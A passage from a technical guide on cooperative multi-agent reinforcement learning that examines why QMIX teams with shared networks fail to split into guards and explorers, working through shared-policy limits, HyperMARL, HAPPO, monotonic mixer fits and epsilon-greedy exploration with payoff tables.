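The analysis so far covers only the reward. Amir and colleagues leave open how the rules of movement affect the gain from a split, and those rules clearly matter in the hunting game, where a guard has to arrive before the prey does. For a particular task, measuring the gain is often easier than deriving it. The script in which every agent does the same job already provides a reference return, so the test only needs a second script, with a sensible split, and a few hundred episodes of each. If the split doesn't earn a higher return, QMIX has not failed by leaving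 the camps empty. If it does, the trained team should be able to reach that return.

The last finding comes from the goal task with the minimum-of-maxima reward, where the agents had a sensor for nearby teammates. As the sensor's range increased from 0 to 0.35, the measured gain from separate networks shrank and then disappeared, because agents with a shared network could now see each other and head for different goals. The task still rewarded a split as much as before, but the agents no longer needed separate networks to make one.

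### When a shared network makes agents act alike

Two QMIX agents that share a network and have no identity number make the same greedy choice as long as their histories match. Random moves can separate them during training, but not once exploration is off.

Agents that choose actions at random, as policy-gradient agents do, can do better than this, though not by much. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with the XOR game. Two agents each choose one of two actions, and the team earns 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. If both agents follow the same policy, which picks the first action with probability $\alpha$, the expected reward is

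$$2\alpha(1-\alpha)\le \tfrac12$$

The shared policy can do no better than have each agent toss a fair coin, which succeeds half the time. Two separate policies earn 1 because each agent can learn a different action. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) proved that a shared policy also falls short in the Specialisation Game, a milder version in which matching actions still earn 0.5. If both agents choose one of the two actions with probability $\alpha$, the expected reward is $0.75-(\alpha-0.5)^2$, so a shared policy earns at most 0.75 out of 1.

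The loss can grow very quickly with team size. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considered an even number $n$ of agents with actions 0 and 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and otherwise earns nothing. A shared policy that chooses 0 with probability $\theta$ earns

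$$2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}\le\frac{2}{2^n}$$

Agents that choose by coin toss succeed with probability 1/2 when there are two of them and 1/128 when there are eight. Much of this drop comes from requiring particular agents to go together. If any four-four division counted, eight coin-tossing agents would succeed 27% of the time. Camps resemble this easier case, since it doesn't matter which agents guard.

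When every agent needs a different job, the loss from sharing one policy grows quickly with the number of agents, even if any agent can take any job. In the permutation game of Fu and colleagues, $n$ agents each choose one of $n$ actions and earn 1 only if all the actions differ. The best shared policy chooses uniformly at random and succeeds with probability $n!/n^n$, which is about 9% for four agents and 0.24% for eight.

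These proofs apply only when the agents' inputs are the same. In the hunting game the inputs differ, and the role team learned to split without identity numbers. To check whether the inputs differ enough in a new task, you can record the scripted split's observations and actions and train the shared network to predict the actions from the observations. If two agents need different actions for the same input, the prediction error will stay above zero however long training lasts. If the error reaches zero, the network can represent the split, but the agents may still fail to learn it from reward.

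### Identity numbers and conflicting updates

The simplest remedy is to give the shared network each agent's identity number as an input. A large enough network can then represent any set of separate policies, but learning them is harder, as Tessera and colleagues found with larger versions of two small games.

In the Specialisation Game with $n$ agents and $n$ actions, an agent earns 1 for an action nobody else chose and $1/k$ for one that $k$ agents chose. In the Synchronisation Game, agents earn 1 only if all of them choose the same action. The agents play ten rounds and see everyone's previous actions. Tessera and colleagues trained each kind of team ten times for 10,000 steps with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The average rewards were:

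| Agents | Specialisation: separate networks | Shared network | Shared, with identity | Synchronisation: separate networks | Shared network | Shared, with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The plain shared network earned about $1/n$ in the Specialisation Game, which is the reward when every agent chooses the same action. With identity numbers it earned roughly twice as much in the larger teams, still far less than the separate networks. The ranking reversed in the Synchronisation Game, where agents with separate networks almost never chose the same action once the team was large.

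Tessera and colleagues traced the weakness of identity numbers to conflicting updates. All the agents see the same thing but need different actions, so one agent's experience raises the probability of an action while another's lowers it through the same weights. They found that updates from different agents tended to point against each other. When they removed the observations and left only the identity numbers, the updates became nearly independent and the reward rose, even with only two agents. In the one-round version of the game, where there is nothing to observe, the shared network with identity numbers also stayed close to the best reward.

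Removing the observations is not a solution, because most tasks need them. But the experiment does explain how a team can have identity numbers and still fail to split. It used single-layer networks trained briefly with a basic method, so the gap may be a different size in QMIX. The cause may well be the same, because corrections from every agent also change the same weights in a shared QMIX network.

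A practical check is to compute the cosine similarity between two agents' gradients at moments when they have similar observations but the script assigns them different jobs. Values well below zero suggest that the agents are undoing each other's learning.

### What the other remedies cost

**Separate networks** remove the conflict but split up the data. In a team of eight, each network learns from one eighth of the experience that a shared network would get. The Synchronisation results show this drawback, and Fu and colleagues found the same in StarCraft with policy-gradient agents. On a map with six units against eight, agents with separate networks won 11% of their battles, while agents with a shared network and identity numbers won 88%. On MMM2 the rates were 13% and 91%. On maps with few agents, the two approaches did about equally well. Fu and colleagues recommend identity numbers in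 every case and separate networks only for small teams.

Selective sharing is a compromise that gives each group of similar agents one network. SePS finds the groups before the main training by clustering the agents' recorded behaviour, so it needs an extra phase of experience, but afterwards each network learns from the data of its whole group. Tessera and colleagues tested it on a navigation task in which up to 30 agents have to infer which landmark to visit. With 30 agents in five equal groups, the shared network with identity numbers scored −835, SePS −422 and the separate networks −403 (higher is better). The difference between the last two is within the uncertainty. With three groups, the shared network with identity numbers scored much closer to the others, so the number of different jobs seems to matter more than the number of agents.

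**Weights from a hypernetwork.** In HyperMARL, the method that Tessera and colleagues propose, a hypernetwork takes a vector $e_i$ that identifies agent $i$ and outputs all the weights of that agent's network, $\theta_i=f_\psi(e_i)$. QMIX also uses hypernetworks, but only to produce the mixer's weights from the state. The agents in HyperMARL have different networks, yet all their experience trains the same parameters $\psi$. The update is

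$$\nabla_\psi J=\sum_i \nabla_\psi f_\psi(e_i)\;\,\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta_i}(u_i\mid\tau_i)\big]$$

where $\pi_{\theta_i}$ is the agent's policy and $A$ measures how much better the joint action turned out than the team's average. The expectation averages over agent $i$'s own experience. Only afterwards does the first factor, which depends on the agent's identity and not on what it observed, translate the result into a change of the shared parameters. Noise from one agent's episodes is therefore less likely to disturb what the network has learned about another agent.

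In a task with four agents and four pieces of food, HyperMARL matched separate networks after 20 million steps. The shared network with identity numbers had not found the best policy even after 40 million steps, nor did it when Tessera and colleagues enlarged it to match HyperMARL's parameter count. When they fed observations into the hypernetwork along with the identity, performance fell, which supports their account of the conflict. HyperMARL also scored −418 on the five-group landmark task, about the same as SePS, without its extra phase.

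HyperMARL needs few extra samples. On StarCraft-like battles that suit identical agents, it reached about the same win rate as a shared network, although the shared network sometimes learned faster early on. Its main drawback is the number of parameters, which for small teams is higher than with either shared or separate networks but hardly grows as the team gets larger.

These experiments all used policy-gradient or actor-critic methods, which train a policy with the help of a value estimate. A hypernetwork could also generate the agent networks in QMIX, because the mixer needs only the values they output, but the results don't show how much that would help.

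### Policy gradients with agent-specific policies

Policy-gradient methods don't need a mixer, so they can also help locate the cause of a failure. If a policy-gradient team with identity numbers learns the split and QMIX doesn't, the task rewards a split and the agents can make one.

Fu and colleagues showed in theory and in practice that two separate policies trained by policy gradient can reach an optimum of the XOR game, even though value decomposition cannot represent the game's rewards exactly. Between the extremes, where each agent always picks the same action, learning could stall only if both agents choose between their two actions with equal probability. Any small difference between the agents is enough to push them away from that point.

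They then turned the game into a task with many steps. In Bridge, two agents start on opposite sides of a bridge that only one can cross at a time, so one has to wait. The agents pay a penalty at each step that grows with their distance from their goals. The best possible reward is −0.48. The results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| QMIX | −1.18 (0.70) |
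| QPLEX | −1.48 (1.30) |
| Policy gradient, shared network | −0.64 (0.02) |
| Policy gradient, shared network with identity | −0.48 (0.00) |
| Policy gradient, separate networks | −0.48 (0.00) |

Fu and colleagues attribute the QMIX and QPLEX results to value decomposition. But both methods, as they describe them, use shared agent networks, and the game looks the same to both agents, so sharing networks may have contributed. The large standard deviations mean that some runs did much better than others.

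The results in football were more mixed. The comparison was with CDS, which adds exploration rewards to QMIX or QPLEX to make the agents behave differently. The table gives median win rates over six runs.

| Scenario | Policy gradient with identity | Policy gradient, separate networks | CDS with QMIX | CDS with QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a keeper | 90.7% | 90.2% | 73.7% | 83.6% |
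| Counter-attack, easy | 79.5% | 92.4% | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Counter-attack, hard | 68.2% | 67.8% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Corner | 27.3% | 21.6% | 1.8% | 20.8% |
| Pass and shoot | 43.4% | 53.3% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Run, pass and shoot | 66.6% | 78.8% | 65.5% | 75.1% |

The better of the two policy-gradient versions won in five of the six scenarios but did much worse in pass and shoot. Fu and colleagues suspect that a reward for moving the ball towards the goal taught the agents a poor habit there. Each agent also received its own reward in these matches, so the table doesn't show how the methods compare when only the team's reward is available.

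Policy-gradient methods usually need more samples than QMIX, because they learn from fresh episodes while QMIX reuses stored ones. The football teams trained for 25 or 50 million frames.

An auto-regressive policy goes a step further. The agents choose in sequence, and each sees the choices of those before it:

$$\pi(u_1,u_2)=\pi(u_1)\,\pi(u_2\mid u_1)$$

In the permutation game with four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward. Separate policies always settled on one of the 24, while the auto-regressive policy learned all of them and chose among them at random. On Bridge, the auto-regressive policy learned to let either agent wait. A team that needs only one good split gains little from this variety. The auto-regressive policy also trains more slowly, and its agents have to tell each other their actions at every step, which many deployed teams can't do.

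Fu and colleagues also added auto-regressive choices to HAPPO, a method from Kuba and colleagues. The two versions won about equally often on the six football scenarios, for example 95.0% against 93.5% in pass and shoot. In the harder scenarios the standard deviations reached 44 percentage points, so the comparison is not very informative there.

### Updating agents one after another

HAPPO is a policy-gradient method for agents with separate networks. It addresses the problem that when agents update at the same time, changes that would each help alone can together make things worse. Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with two agents whose reward is the product $a_1a_2$ of their actions. The agents' average actions are −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.06, and each may move its average by at most 1. If only agent 1 moves, to 0.75, or only agent 2 moves, to −0.75, the expected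 reward rises to 0.19. If both move, it falls to −0.56. Two agents beside an empty camp can make the same mistake when both decide to step in, or when both leave it to the other.

In HAPPO the agents update one after another, and each takes the earlier updates into account. In the example, once agent 1 has moved to 0.75, agent 2's best move is to increase to 1.25, and the expected reward reaches 0.94. Kuba and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the method never lowers the team's expected reward.

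The guarantee doesn't ensure a split, because the idealised method converges to a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own behaviour. If all three camps must hold and nobody is guarding, an agent that starts guarding saves only one camp, and the team still loses. Having nobody guard is therefore an equilibrium, and the team could settle there.

Later work has refined HAPPO and given reasons to doubt that it is necessary. HATRPO, a closely related method, limits how far each agent's policy may move in one update, with the same limit for all. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) argues that this slows learning when some agents have more to learn than others, and proposes two variants, HATRPO-G and HATRPO-W, that divide the total allowance unequally among the agents. This could affect a split team if, for example, the hunters already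 play well and the guards have barely started to learn. On a simulated humanoid whose 17 joints are separate agents, Tessera and colleagues found that HyperMARL matched HAPPO while updating all the agents at once.

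## Check whether a monotonic mixer can fit the reward

If the task rewards a split and the agents can make one, the next thing to check is the mixer. A monotonic mixer can match some reward tables exactly but has to distort others. For a small version of a task, you can work out by hand which kind of table it has and whether any distortion changes what the agents do.

In this section's example, two agents have a camp that needs one guard. Each agent chooses to guard (G) or explore (E), so GE means agent 1 guards and agent 2 explores. One guard and one explorer earn 10. Two guards earn 0 because nobody explores, and two explorers lose 5 because the camp falls.

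| | Agent 2 guards | Agent 2 explores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 guards | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 explores | 10 | −5 |

### When a teammate's choice reverses an agent's ranking

Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, defined the payoffs that QMIX cannot match. Fix the state and the teammates' joint action $u_{-i}$. The returns then rank agent $i$'s actions from best to worst. Let $C(i,u_{-i})$ be the set of all rankings that agree with these returns, which has more than one member if two actions tie. The payoff is non-monotonic if some agent's teammates have two joint actions for which

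$$C(i,u_{-i})\cap C(i,u'_{-i})=\varnothing$$

so that no single ranking of the agent's actions is right in both cases.

You can check whether a payoff is monotonic by comparing two actions at a time. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a payoff monotonic if, for every agent and every pair of its actions, one action is at least as good as the other whatever the teammates do. This agrees with the definition based on ranking, because if no single ranking of an agent's actions holds for everything the teammates might do, the order of some pair must depend on what they do. In the camp example, guarding earns 10 less than exploring when the teammate guards and 15 more when the teammate explores, so the payoff is non-monotonic.

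A monotonic mixer can fit some payoff tables that look irregular. One of Tao and colleagues' examples has the rows (8, 9, 7), (2, 3, 1) and (5, 6, 4). The first row is highest and the second lowest in every column, and the second column is highest and the third lowest in every row. A non-monotonic table doesn't always lead the mixer to the wrong joint action. The table with rows (9, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 0) is non-monotonic, but the closest monotonic table still has its highest value in the cell that held the 9.

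To run the test on a real task:

1. Save a simulator state in which nobody has a job yet, such as two agents at the same distance from an empty camp with a prey on its way.
2. Replace single moves with whole jobs. "Guard" means walking to the camp and staying there, and "explore" means following a hunting script. Single moves tell you little, because guarding pays off much later.
3. For every combination of jobs, restart from the saved state, play a few hundred episodes to the end and average the returns.
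4. For each agent and each pair of jobs, subtract one job's return from the other's, once for every combination of the teammates' jobs. If the sign changes by more than the noise in the averages, the payoff is non-monotonic.

Eight agents with two jobs have 256 combinations. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of guards matters, and nine averages are enough.

### Two agents that could swap jobs

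For some payoffs the trouble goes beyond monotonic mixers. Fu and colleagues proved that no method satisfying IGM can represent the XOR game, where two agents have to act differently. The proof is short if the definition of IGM allows for ties, as it does in the version that Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use. Let $B_i$ be the set of agent $i$'s highest-valued actions. IGM then requires

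$$B_1\times B_2\times\dots\times B_n=\arg\max_{\mathbf u}Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf u)$$

In the XOR game, a team value that satisfies IGM can't equal the reward. If it did, its best joint actions would be (1,2) and (2,1). Each agent plays action 1 in one of them and action 2 in the other, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ must each contain both actions. Their product then contains (1,1), which contradicts IGM because (1,1) has reward 0. This holds whether or not the agents share a network.

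The permutation game, in which $n$ agents must choose $n$ different actions, works the same way. Every agent plays every action in at least one best joint action, so each $B_i$ contains all $n$ actions. The product of these sets has $n^n$ members, but only $n!$ joint actions earn the reward.

In a task where two agents have different jobs and can swap them without changing the reward, both arrangements are best. Each agent's set of best actions must then contain both jobs, so the product of these sets includes the cases where both agents do the same job. No IGM method can fit the reward exactly unless those cases are just as good. The camp example is such a task, because GE and EG both earn 10.

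Fu and colleagues checked the XOR result by fitting VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the reward table, with all four joint actions equally common in the data. Over six runs, none reached zero error.

The theorem rules out less than it seems to, however. Tao and colleagues write IGM with ⊆ in place of the equals sign, since the team value may have more maxima than the agents' own values do. Under that reading, the agents can rank GE first while EG ties with it in the team value, and the contradiction disappears. Even under the strict reading, the error can be as small as you like if the mixer covers all of IGM. Baisero and colleagues write every such team value as

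$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf h,\mathbf u)=w(\mathbf h,\mathbf u)\,f(A_1,\dots,A_n)+b(\mathbf h)$$

where $\mathbf h$ is the joint history and $A_i$ is the value of agent $i$'s action minus the value of its best action. The function $f$ is 0 if every agent takes its best action and negative otherwise, and $w$ can be any positive number. If the agents rank GE first, a tiny $w$ for EG gives it a team value of 9.99. A monotonic mixer has no such freedom, and its error in the camp game has a floor well above zero.

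Ties also cause trouble when agents act. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that when each agent picks its own part of some best joint action, the agents may combine parts of different ones, and the result can be arbitrarily bad. In the camp game, GE and EG are both best, so one agent may explore as its part of GE while the other explores as its part of EG.

### The closest monotonic table

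Suppose the training data contain all four joint actions equally often, as they would under a fixed, uniformly random policy. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Monotonicity* that learning from such a policy is plain regression, where training looks for the team values with the smallest squared distance from the reward table. A monotonic mixer can only use tables in which, for some ranking of each agent's actions, the team value never rises when an agent switches to a lower-ranked action. Two agents with two actions each have four combinations of rankings, so there are four small regression problems to solve.

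If both agents rank guarding first, a monotonic mixer must give GG at least as high a team value as GE and EG, although GG earns 0 and the other two earn 10. The least-squares fit therefore gives all three cells their average, (0 + 10 + 10)/3 = 6.67. EE can't have a higher value than the other cells, and its reward of −5 already meets that constraint, so the mixer can fit it exactly. The total squared error is 6.67² + 2 × 3.33² = 66.7.

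If agent 1 ranks guarding first and agent 2 ranks exploring first, GE ranks highest and keeps its value of 10. EG ranks lowest although it also earns 10, so the best fit gives EG, GG and EE their average of 1.67. The error is 116.7, and swapping the two agents' rankings gives the same error. If both agents rank exploring first, the best fit gives EE, GE and EG their average of 5, and the error is 150.

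| Joint action | Reward | Guard first for both | Correct split | Explore first for both | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 0 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 6.25 |
| GE | 10 | 6.67 | 10 | 5 | 3.75 |
| EG | 10 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 5 | 3.75 |
| EE | −5 | −5 | 1.67 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Squared error | | 66.7 | 116.7 | 150 | 156.3 |
| Greedy joint action | | GG | GE | EE | GG |
| Team earns | | 0 | 10 | −5 | 0 |

With the closest monotonic table, both agents therefore guard, and the team earns 0 instead of 10. The three-way tie at 6.67 doesn't change this, because each agent chooses by comparing only its own two values, and guarding has the higher one.

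Only one VDN table is closest to the reward table. Each of its cells is the reward table's row average plus its column average minus the overall average, so VDN ranks an agent's actions by their average reward over the teammate's actions. Guarding averages 5 and exploring 2.5, so both agents guard. This effect is called relative overgeneralisation. Exploring is necessary for the best outcome, but it has a lower average because it gives a low reward with one of the teammate's actions.

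A heavier penalty for an empty camp makes the correct split harder to fit. If the reward for EE is −20 instead of −5, the error of the table that picks the correct split rises to 466.7, while the error of the table that ranks guarding first for both agents stays at 66.7. If the two bad outcomes swap rewards, so that two guards get −5 and two explorers get 0, both agents explore under the closest table.

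### The same camp with eight agents

With a larger team, this game produces the same failure as the hunting game. The team earns 10 for each explorer if at least one agent guards, and loses 5 if nobody does. With two agents, this is the game above. With eight, the best plan is one guard and seven explorers, which earns 70.

Suppose all eight agents rank exploring first. A monotonic mixer must then assign the joint action with no guard a value at least as high as that of each of the eight joint actions with one guard, although its reward is −5 and theirs is 70. The best fit gives all nine cells their average, (−5 + 8 × 70)/9 = 61.7, and fits the other 247 cells exactly, so the total squared error is 5,000.

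Suppose instead that at least one agent ranks guarding first. Its teammates have 128 joint actions, and in 127 of them somebody already guards, so this agent would earn the team 10 more by exploring. A monotonic mixer can't give exploring the higher value in those cases, so each of the 127 pairs of cells adds at least 50 to the error, for a total of at least 6,350. The closest monotonic table therefore has everybody exploring. It gives this joint action a team value of 61.7, but the team actually loses 5. VDN also has everybody exploring, since guarding averages 9.3 less than exploring.

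The lost camp is one cell out of 256, so a large error there adds little to the total error compared with many small errors elsewhere. In real training, the cells would not be equally common, because agents that all prefer exploring would visit this cell repeatedly.

### Learning as a projection

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, describe an idealised form of QMIX in these terms. Each iteration first computes the usual training target for every joint action. It then replaces the table of targets with the closest monotonic one:

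$$\Pi Q=\arg\min_{q\in\mathcal Q^{mix}}\sum_{\mathbf u}\big(Q(s,\mathbf u)-q(s,\mathbf u)\big)^2$$

Here $\mathcal Q^{mix}$ is the set of all team values that a monotonic function of agent values can produce. The second step is a projection, which picks the nearest point in this set. The idealised method updates every joint action in every state and solves each problem exactly, so any remaining failure comes from the monotonic restriction, not from poor exploration or limited computing power. In practice, QMIX weights each joint action by how often it occurs in the stored episodes.

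An error in one state also spreads to earlier ones, because the target for the previous step uses the highest team value in that state. In the eight-agent game, the target would use 61.7 for a state worth −5 under the team's own policy.

Rashid and colleagues illustrate the projection with two payoff tables. The first is the XOR game with the rewards reversed, so that matching actions earn 1 and different actions earn 0. They list two closest tables, each with 1 for one of the matching joint actions and 1/3 everywhere else. The closest table isn't unique, so repeated projection has no single table to converge to. Two more tables, which they don't list, have the same squared error of 2/3. Each gives 2/3 to both matching joint actions and one mismatch, and 0 to the other mismatch. The agents' greedy joint action is then the mismatch valued at 2/3, which earns 0.

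The second table comes from Son and colleagues. Two agents choose among A, B and C. They earn 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Rashid and colleagues give a closest monotonic table that would lead the team to earn 0 instead of 8, but a recalculation doesn't support it:

| Team values | Squared error | Team earns |
|---|---|---|
| −12 whenever anyone chooses A, 0 otherwise (the published table) | 400 | 0 |
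| −8 whenever anyone chooses A, 0 otherwise | 320 | 0 |
| 8 if both choose A, −6 otherwise | 288 | 8 |

The projection gets this game right, but it fails in a very similar game from Tao and colleagues. They changed two of the zeros, so that the team earns 3 if both agents choose B and 5 if both choose C. After comparing every ranking of the actions, they found a mean squared error of 36.22 for the best table that ranks C highest and 45.56 for the best one that ranks A highest. The projection therefore picks C, and the team earns 5 instead of 8. So the general claim of *Weighted QMIX* holds, though its own example doesn't show it.

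Training can also stop at a monotonic table that isn't the closest fit to the reward table. Hu and colleagues trained QMIX with epsilon-greedy exploration on Son and colleagues' game, with the best reward raised to 12. The network learned almost exactly the published pattern of −12 and 0, and the team earned a reward of 0.

The loss can be large. Mahajan and colleagues analysed games with three or more actions in which most joint actions earn a safe reward $R$, one earns $R+\delta$, and a few near misses earn 0. They proved that QMIX settles for less than the best under equal sampling if

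$$\delta\le R\left[\sqrt{\frac{a(b+1)}{a+b}}-1\right]$$

where $a$ is the number of joint actions that earn $R$ and $b$ the number that earn 0. For two agents with three actions, $a=6$ and $b=2$, and QMIX can miss a joint action that pays 50% more than the safe one. For eight agents with three actions, it can miss one that pays almost three times as much.

### A split that fits the mixer but not the data

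A monotonic mixer can still represent the split. For any joint action, if each agent assigns a value of 1 to its own part and 0 to everything else, the sum of the values is highest only at that joint action, so even VDN can represent it. Rashid and colleagues state more generally that every deterministic policy is the greedy policy of some monotonic function. This is why the role-based team in the hunting game could guard and hunt with a monotonic mixer.

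In the table for the correct split, GE has exactly the right value. The whole error of 116.7 comes from the three joint actions that the team would never choose: 2.8 from GG, 44.4 from EE and 69.4 from EG. EG contributes the most because it is just as good as GE but cannot have a higher value than GG or EE. Giving the unchosen joint actions less weight would therefore make the split easier to learn without a more expressive mixer, and Weighted QMIX is built on this idea.

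### What the standard QMIX network can fit

So far the calculations have assumed a mixer that can produce every monotonic table. Rashid and colleagues mention that a real network covers only some of them, and the missing ones matter for guarding. In the standard mixer all weights are non-negative, and the slope of the activation function never falls as its input grows. It follows that, if H stands for an agent's higher value and L for its lower one,

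$$Q_{tot}(H,H)-Q_{tot}(L,H)\;\ge\;Q_{tot}(H,L)-Q_{tot}(L,L)$$

With the standard mixer, if both agents rank guarding first, the second guard must add at least as much to the team value as the first. Suppose a camp needs only one guard, so one or two guards earn 10 and no guards earn 0. This payoff passes the ranking test, but the standard mixer can't fit it because the first guard adds 10 and the second adds nothing.

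In the two-agent camp game, this limit makes the correct split the best fit. If both agents rank guarding first, the standard mixer can do no better than VDN's table, which has an error of 156.3. The table for the correct split satisfies the inequality, so its error stays at 116.7. Training may still miss the split, because moving from one ranking to the other requires one agent's two values to cross, and the error at the crossing point is at least 162.5. The error of a run that has settled near 156.3 would have to rise before it could fall. A mixer that starts out nearly linear will tend to settle near 156.3 first, because guarding has the higher average reward. With eight agents, the limit doesn't change the best fit, in which every agent explores. Its error is at most 6,971, compared with more than 10,900 if any agent ranks guarding first.

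The table that Mahajan and colleagues' QMIX learned under equal sampling also shows signs of a mixer that can't fit every monotonic table. In their game, both agents choosing A earns 10.4, both choosing B earns 10, one A and one B earn 0, and any joint action with a C earns 10. The network gave CC a team value of 11.87, more than any joint action earns. Lowering this value to 10 would have reduced the error and kept the table monotonic. The learned values are also almost exactly a sum of one term per agent, as in VDN. The team lost little by choosing CC, which earns 10, while the best joint action earns 10.4.

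The safest check is to fit the small reward table with the mixer code you plan to use, from perhaps 20 random starting points, and count how often each joint action gets the highest fitted value.

### When a split does no harm

A monotonic mixer can handle a split if something other than the teammates' choices decides who guards. Non-monotonic payoffs are defined one state at a time, and Rashid and colleagues let the mixer's weights change with the state, so an agent can rank guarding first in one state and exploring first in another without breaking monotonicity. In the StarCraft battle with Stalkers and Zealots, unit type largely determines who should block and who should shoot.

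Agents' positions can be enough for a monotonic mixer to favor the correct split, even if they don't remove the conflict entirely. Suppose agent 2 starts far from the camp and arrives late, so that EG earns 2 instead of 10. Both agents' rankings still depend on the teammate, so the payoff fails the test. But the closest monotonic table now favors the correct split, with an error of 24.5, compared with 50 for a table that ranks guarding first. The split is the best fit when EG earns less than 5, half of what GE earns, and VDN switches to the split at the same point.

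The conflict may also be brief. Once one agent stands in the camp, the state has changed, and exploring is better for the other agent. This only helps if the other agent can tell that the camp is occupied. Otherwise, it has to rank its actions the same way whether or not the camp is occupied.

In the hunting game, the agents that became guards in the role-based team had started near the camps and the defence tools. The reward in that game may well be closer to the harmless case than to the symmetric game, which would make the monotonic mixer a less likely cause of QMIX's failure. The test is worth repeating from several saved states, including some where one agent is clearly better placed to guard. If the closest monotonic table gives the wrong joint action only when the agents are equally well placed, and the real task seldom starts that way, replacing the mixer will probably not help much.

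## Check whether exploration can reach the split

The fits in the previous section weighted every joint action equally. A real QMIX team trains on steps it has played, and once ε has fallen, most of those steps contain the actions the agents already prefer. Even if the mixer can represent the split, the team may never try it often enough to learn its value.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much each joint action counts. Let $\pi(\mathbf u\mid\boldsymbol\tau)$ be the probability that the exploring team plays $\mathbf u$, and $y$ the usual training target. If the stored steps roughly follow the team's current behaviour, training minimises

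$$\sum_{\mathbf u}\pi(\mathbf u\mid\boldsymbol\tau)\,\big(Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf u)-y\big)^2$$

A large error on a rare joint action therefore adds almost nothing to the loss. The weights also change during training, because a new fit can change which actions the agents prefer, which changes the data and so the next fit. Tao and colleagues built a formal theory of where this loop settles, which is mainly relevant to the choice of mixer.

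### The two-agent camp game with epsilon-greedy agents

In the camp game, one guard and one explorer earn 10, two guards earn 0 and two explorers lose 5. With ε at 0.1, each agent takes its greedy action 95% of the time, because half of its random moves match that action. If both agents currently prefer guarding, they play GG on 90.25% of steps, GE and EG on 4.75% each, and EE on 0.25%.

The best monotonic fit to these data has both agents ranking exploring first. It gives GG its true value of 0 and the other three joint actions their weighted average, 9.6. This is far too high for EE, but EE is so rare that the weighted squared error is only 0.55. The best fit that ranks GE first has an error of 4.59, because it must give EG, which also earns 10, the same value as GG. So both agents switch to exploring, and the team loses 5. The table repeats the calculation from each starting point.

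| Current greedy joint action | Error if both rank guarding first | Error if both rank exploring first | Error if GE ranks first | Next greedy joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 8.60 | 0.55 | 4.59 | EE |
| EE | 0.24 | 19.37 | 10.15 | GG |
| GE | 4.51 | 10.15 | 0.53 | GE |

A learner that refits its table completely each time swaps forever between two guards and two explorers. If it started from GE (one guard and one explorer), it would stay there. The standard QMIX network cannot produce the tables with errors of 0.55 and 0.24. The best tables it can produce instead have an error of 1.41 and lead to the same swapping.

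When GE is the greedy joint action, the best fit keeps it greedy only while ε is below about 0.64. At higher values, random moves bring in too much data from other joint actions. With ε at 1, the best fit has both agents guarding, and this holds until ε falls to about 0.70, when the swapping starts. Lowering ε gradually from 1 therefore doesn't lead this idealised learner to the split.

### What changes in real training

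Two agents with a shared network and identical inputs always act alike, so they can only reach GG or EE. If their networks or inputs differ, noise can help them reach a split. Each update changes a network's values only slightly, so two agents with different values seldom switch preference at the same update. Between the two switches, one agent guards and the other explores. The new data reinforce this split, so it can become permanent if the second agent doesn't switch too soon.

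A replay buffer, which stores the past episodes QMIX trains on, helps in a similar way. Suppose it is full of steps from a period when both agents guarded, and both have just switched to exploring. As new steps make EE less rare, its low reward starts to affect the fit. The split gives the best fit once about 3% of the stored steps come from the exploring period, and remains the best fit until that share reaches about 19%. In the meantime, the team has started to play the split and store evidence for it. If the learner replaced its whole buffer at once, it would skip this range.

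These calculations assume that training finds the best fit at every moment. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the networks, can settle on a suboptimal joint policy even when the value decomposition can represent every team value. Which policy it reaches depends on the starting parameters. Some runs on the same task may therefore split the team while others don't, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a method can learn the split.

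Still, this game should be fairly easy for two agents with different inputs. From GG or EE, one random move by one agent is enough to earn 10.

### When three guards have to act together

A larger team can face a much harder problem. Suppose eight agents have to protect three camps, and each guard goes to a different camp as long as one is free. With fewer than three guards the team loses the camps anyway, so a guard only takes away a hunter. The team's reward in one step depends on the number of guards:

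| Guards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Each further guard lowers the reward by 1. Every agent currently prefers hunting, and ε is 0.1, so each agent guards on 5% of the steps. For any one agent, the chance that none of its seven teammates guards is 69.8%, that exactly one guards is 25.7%, and that exactly two guard is 4.1%. On average the team earns about 1.14 when this agent guards and 1.69 when it hunts, so guarding looks worse even though the best plan needs three guards.

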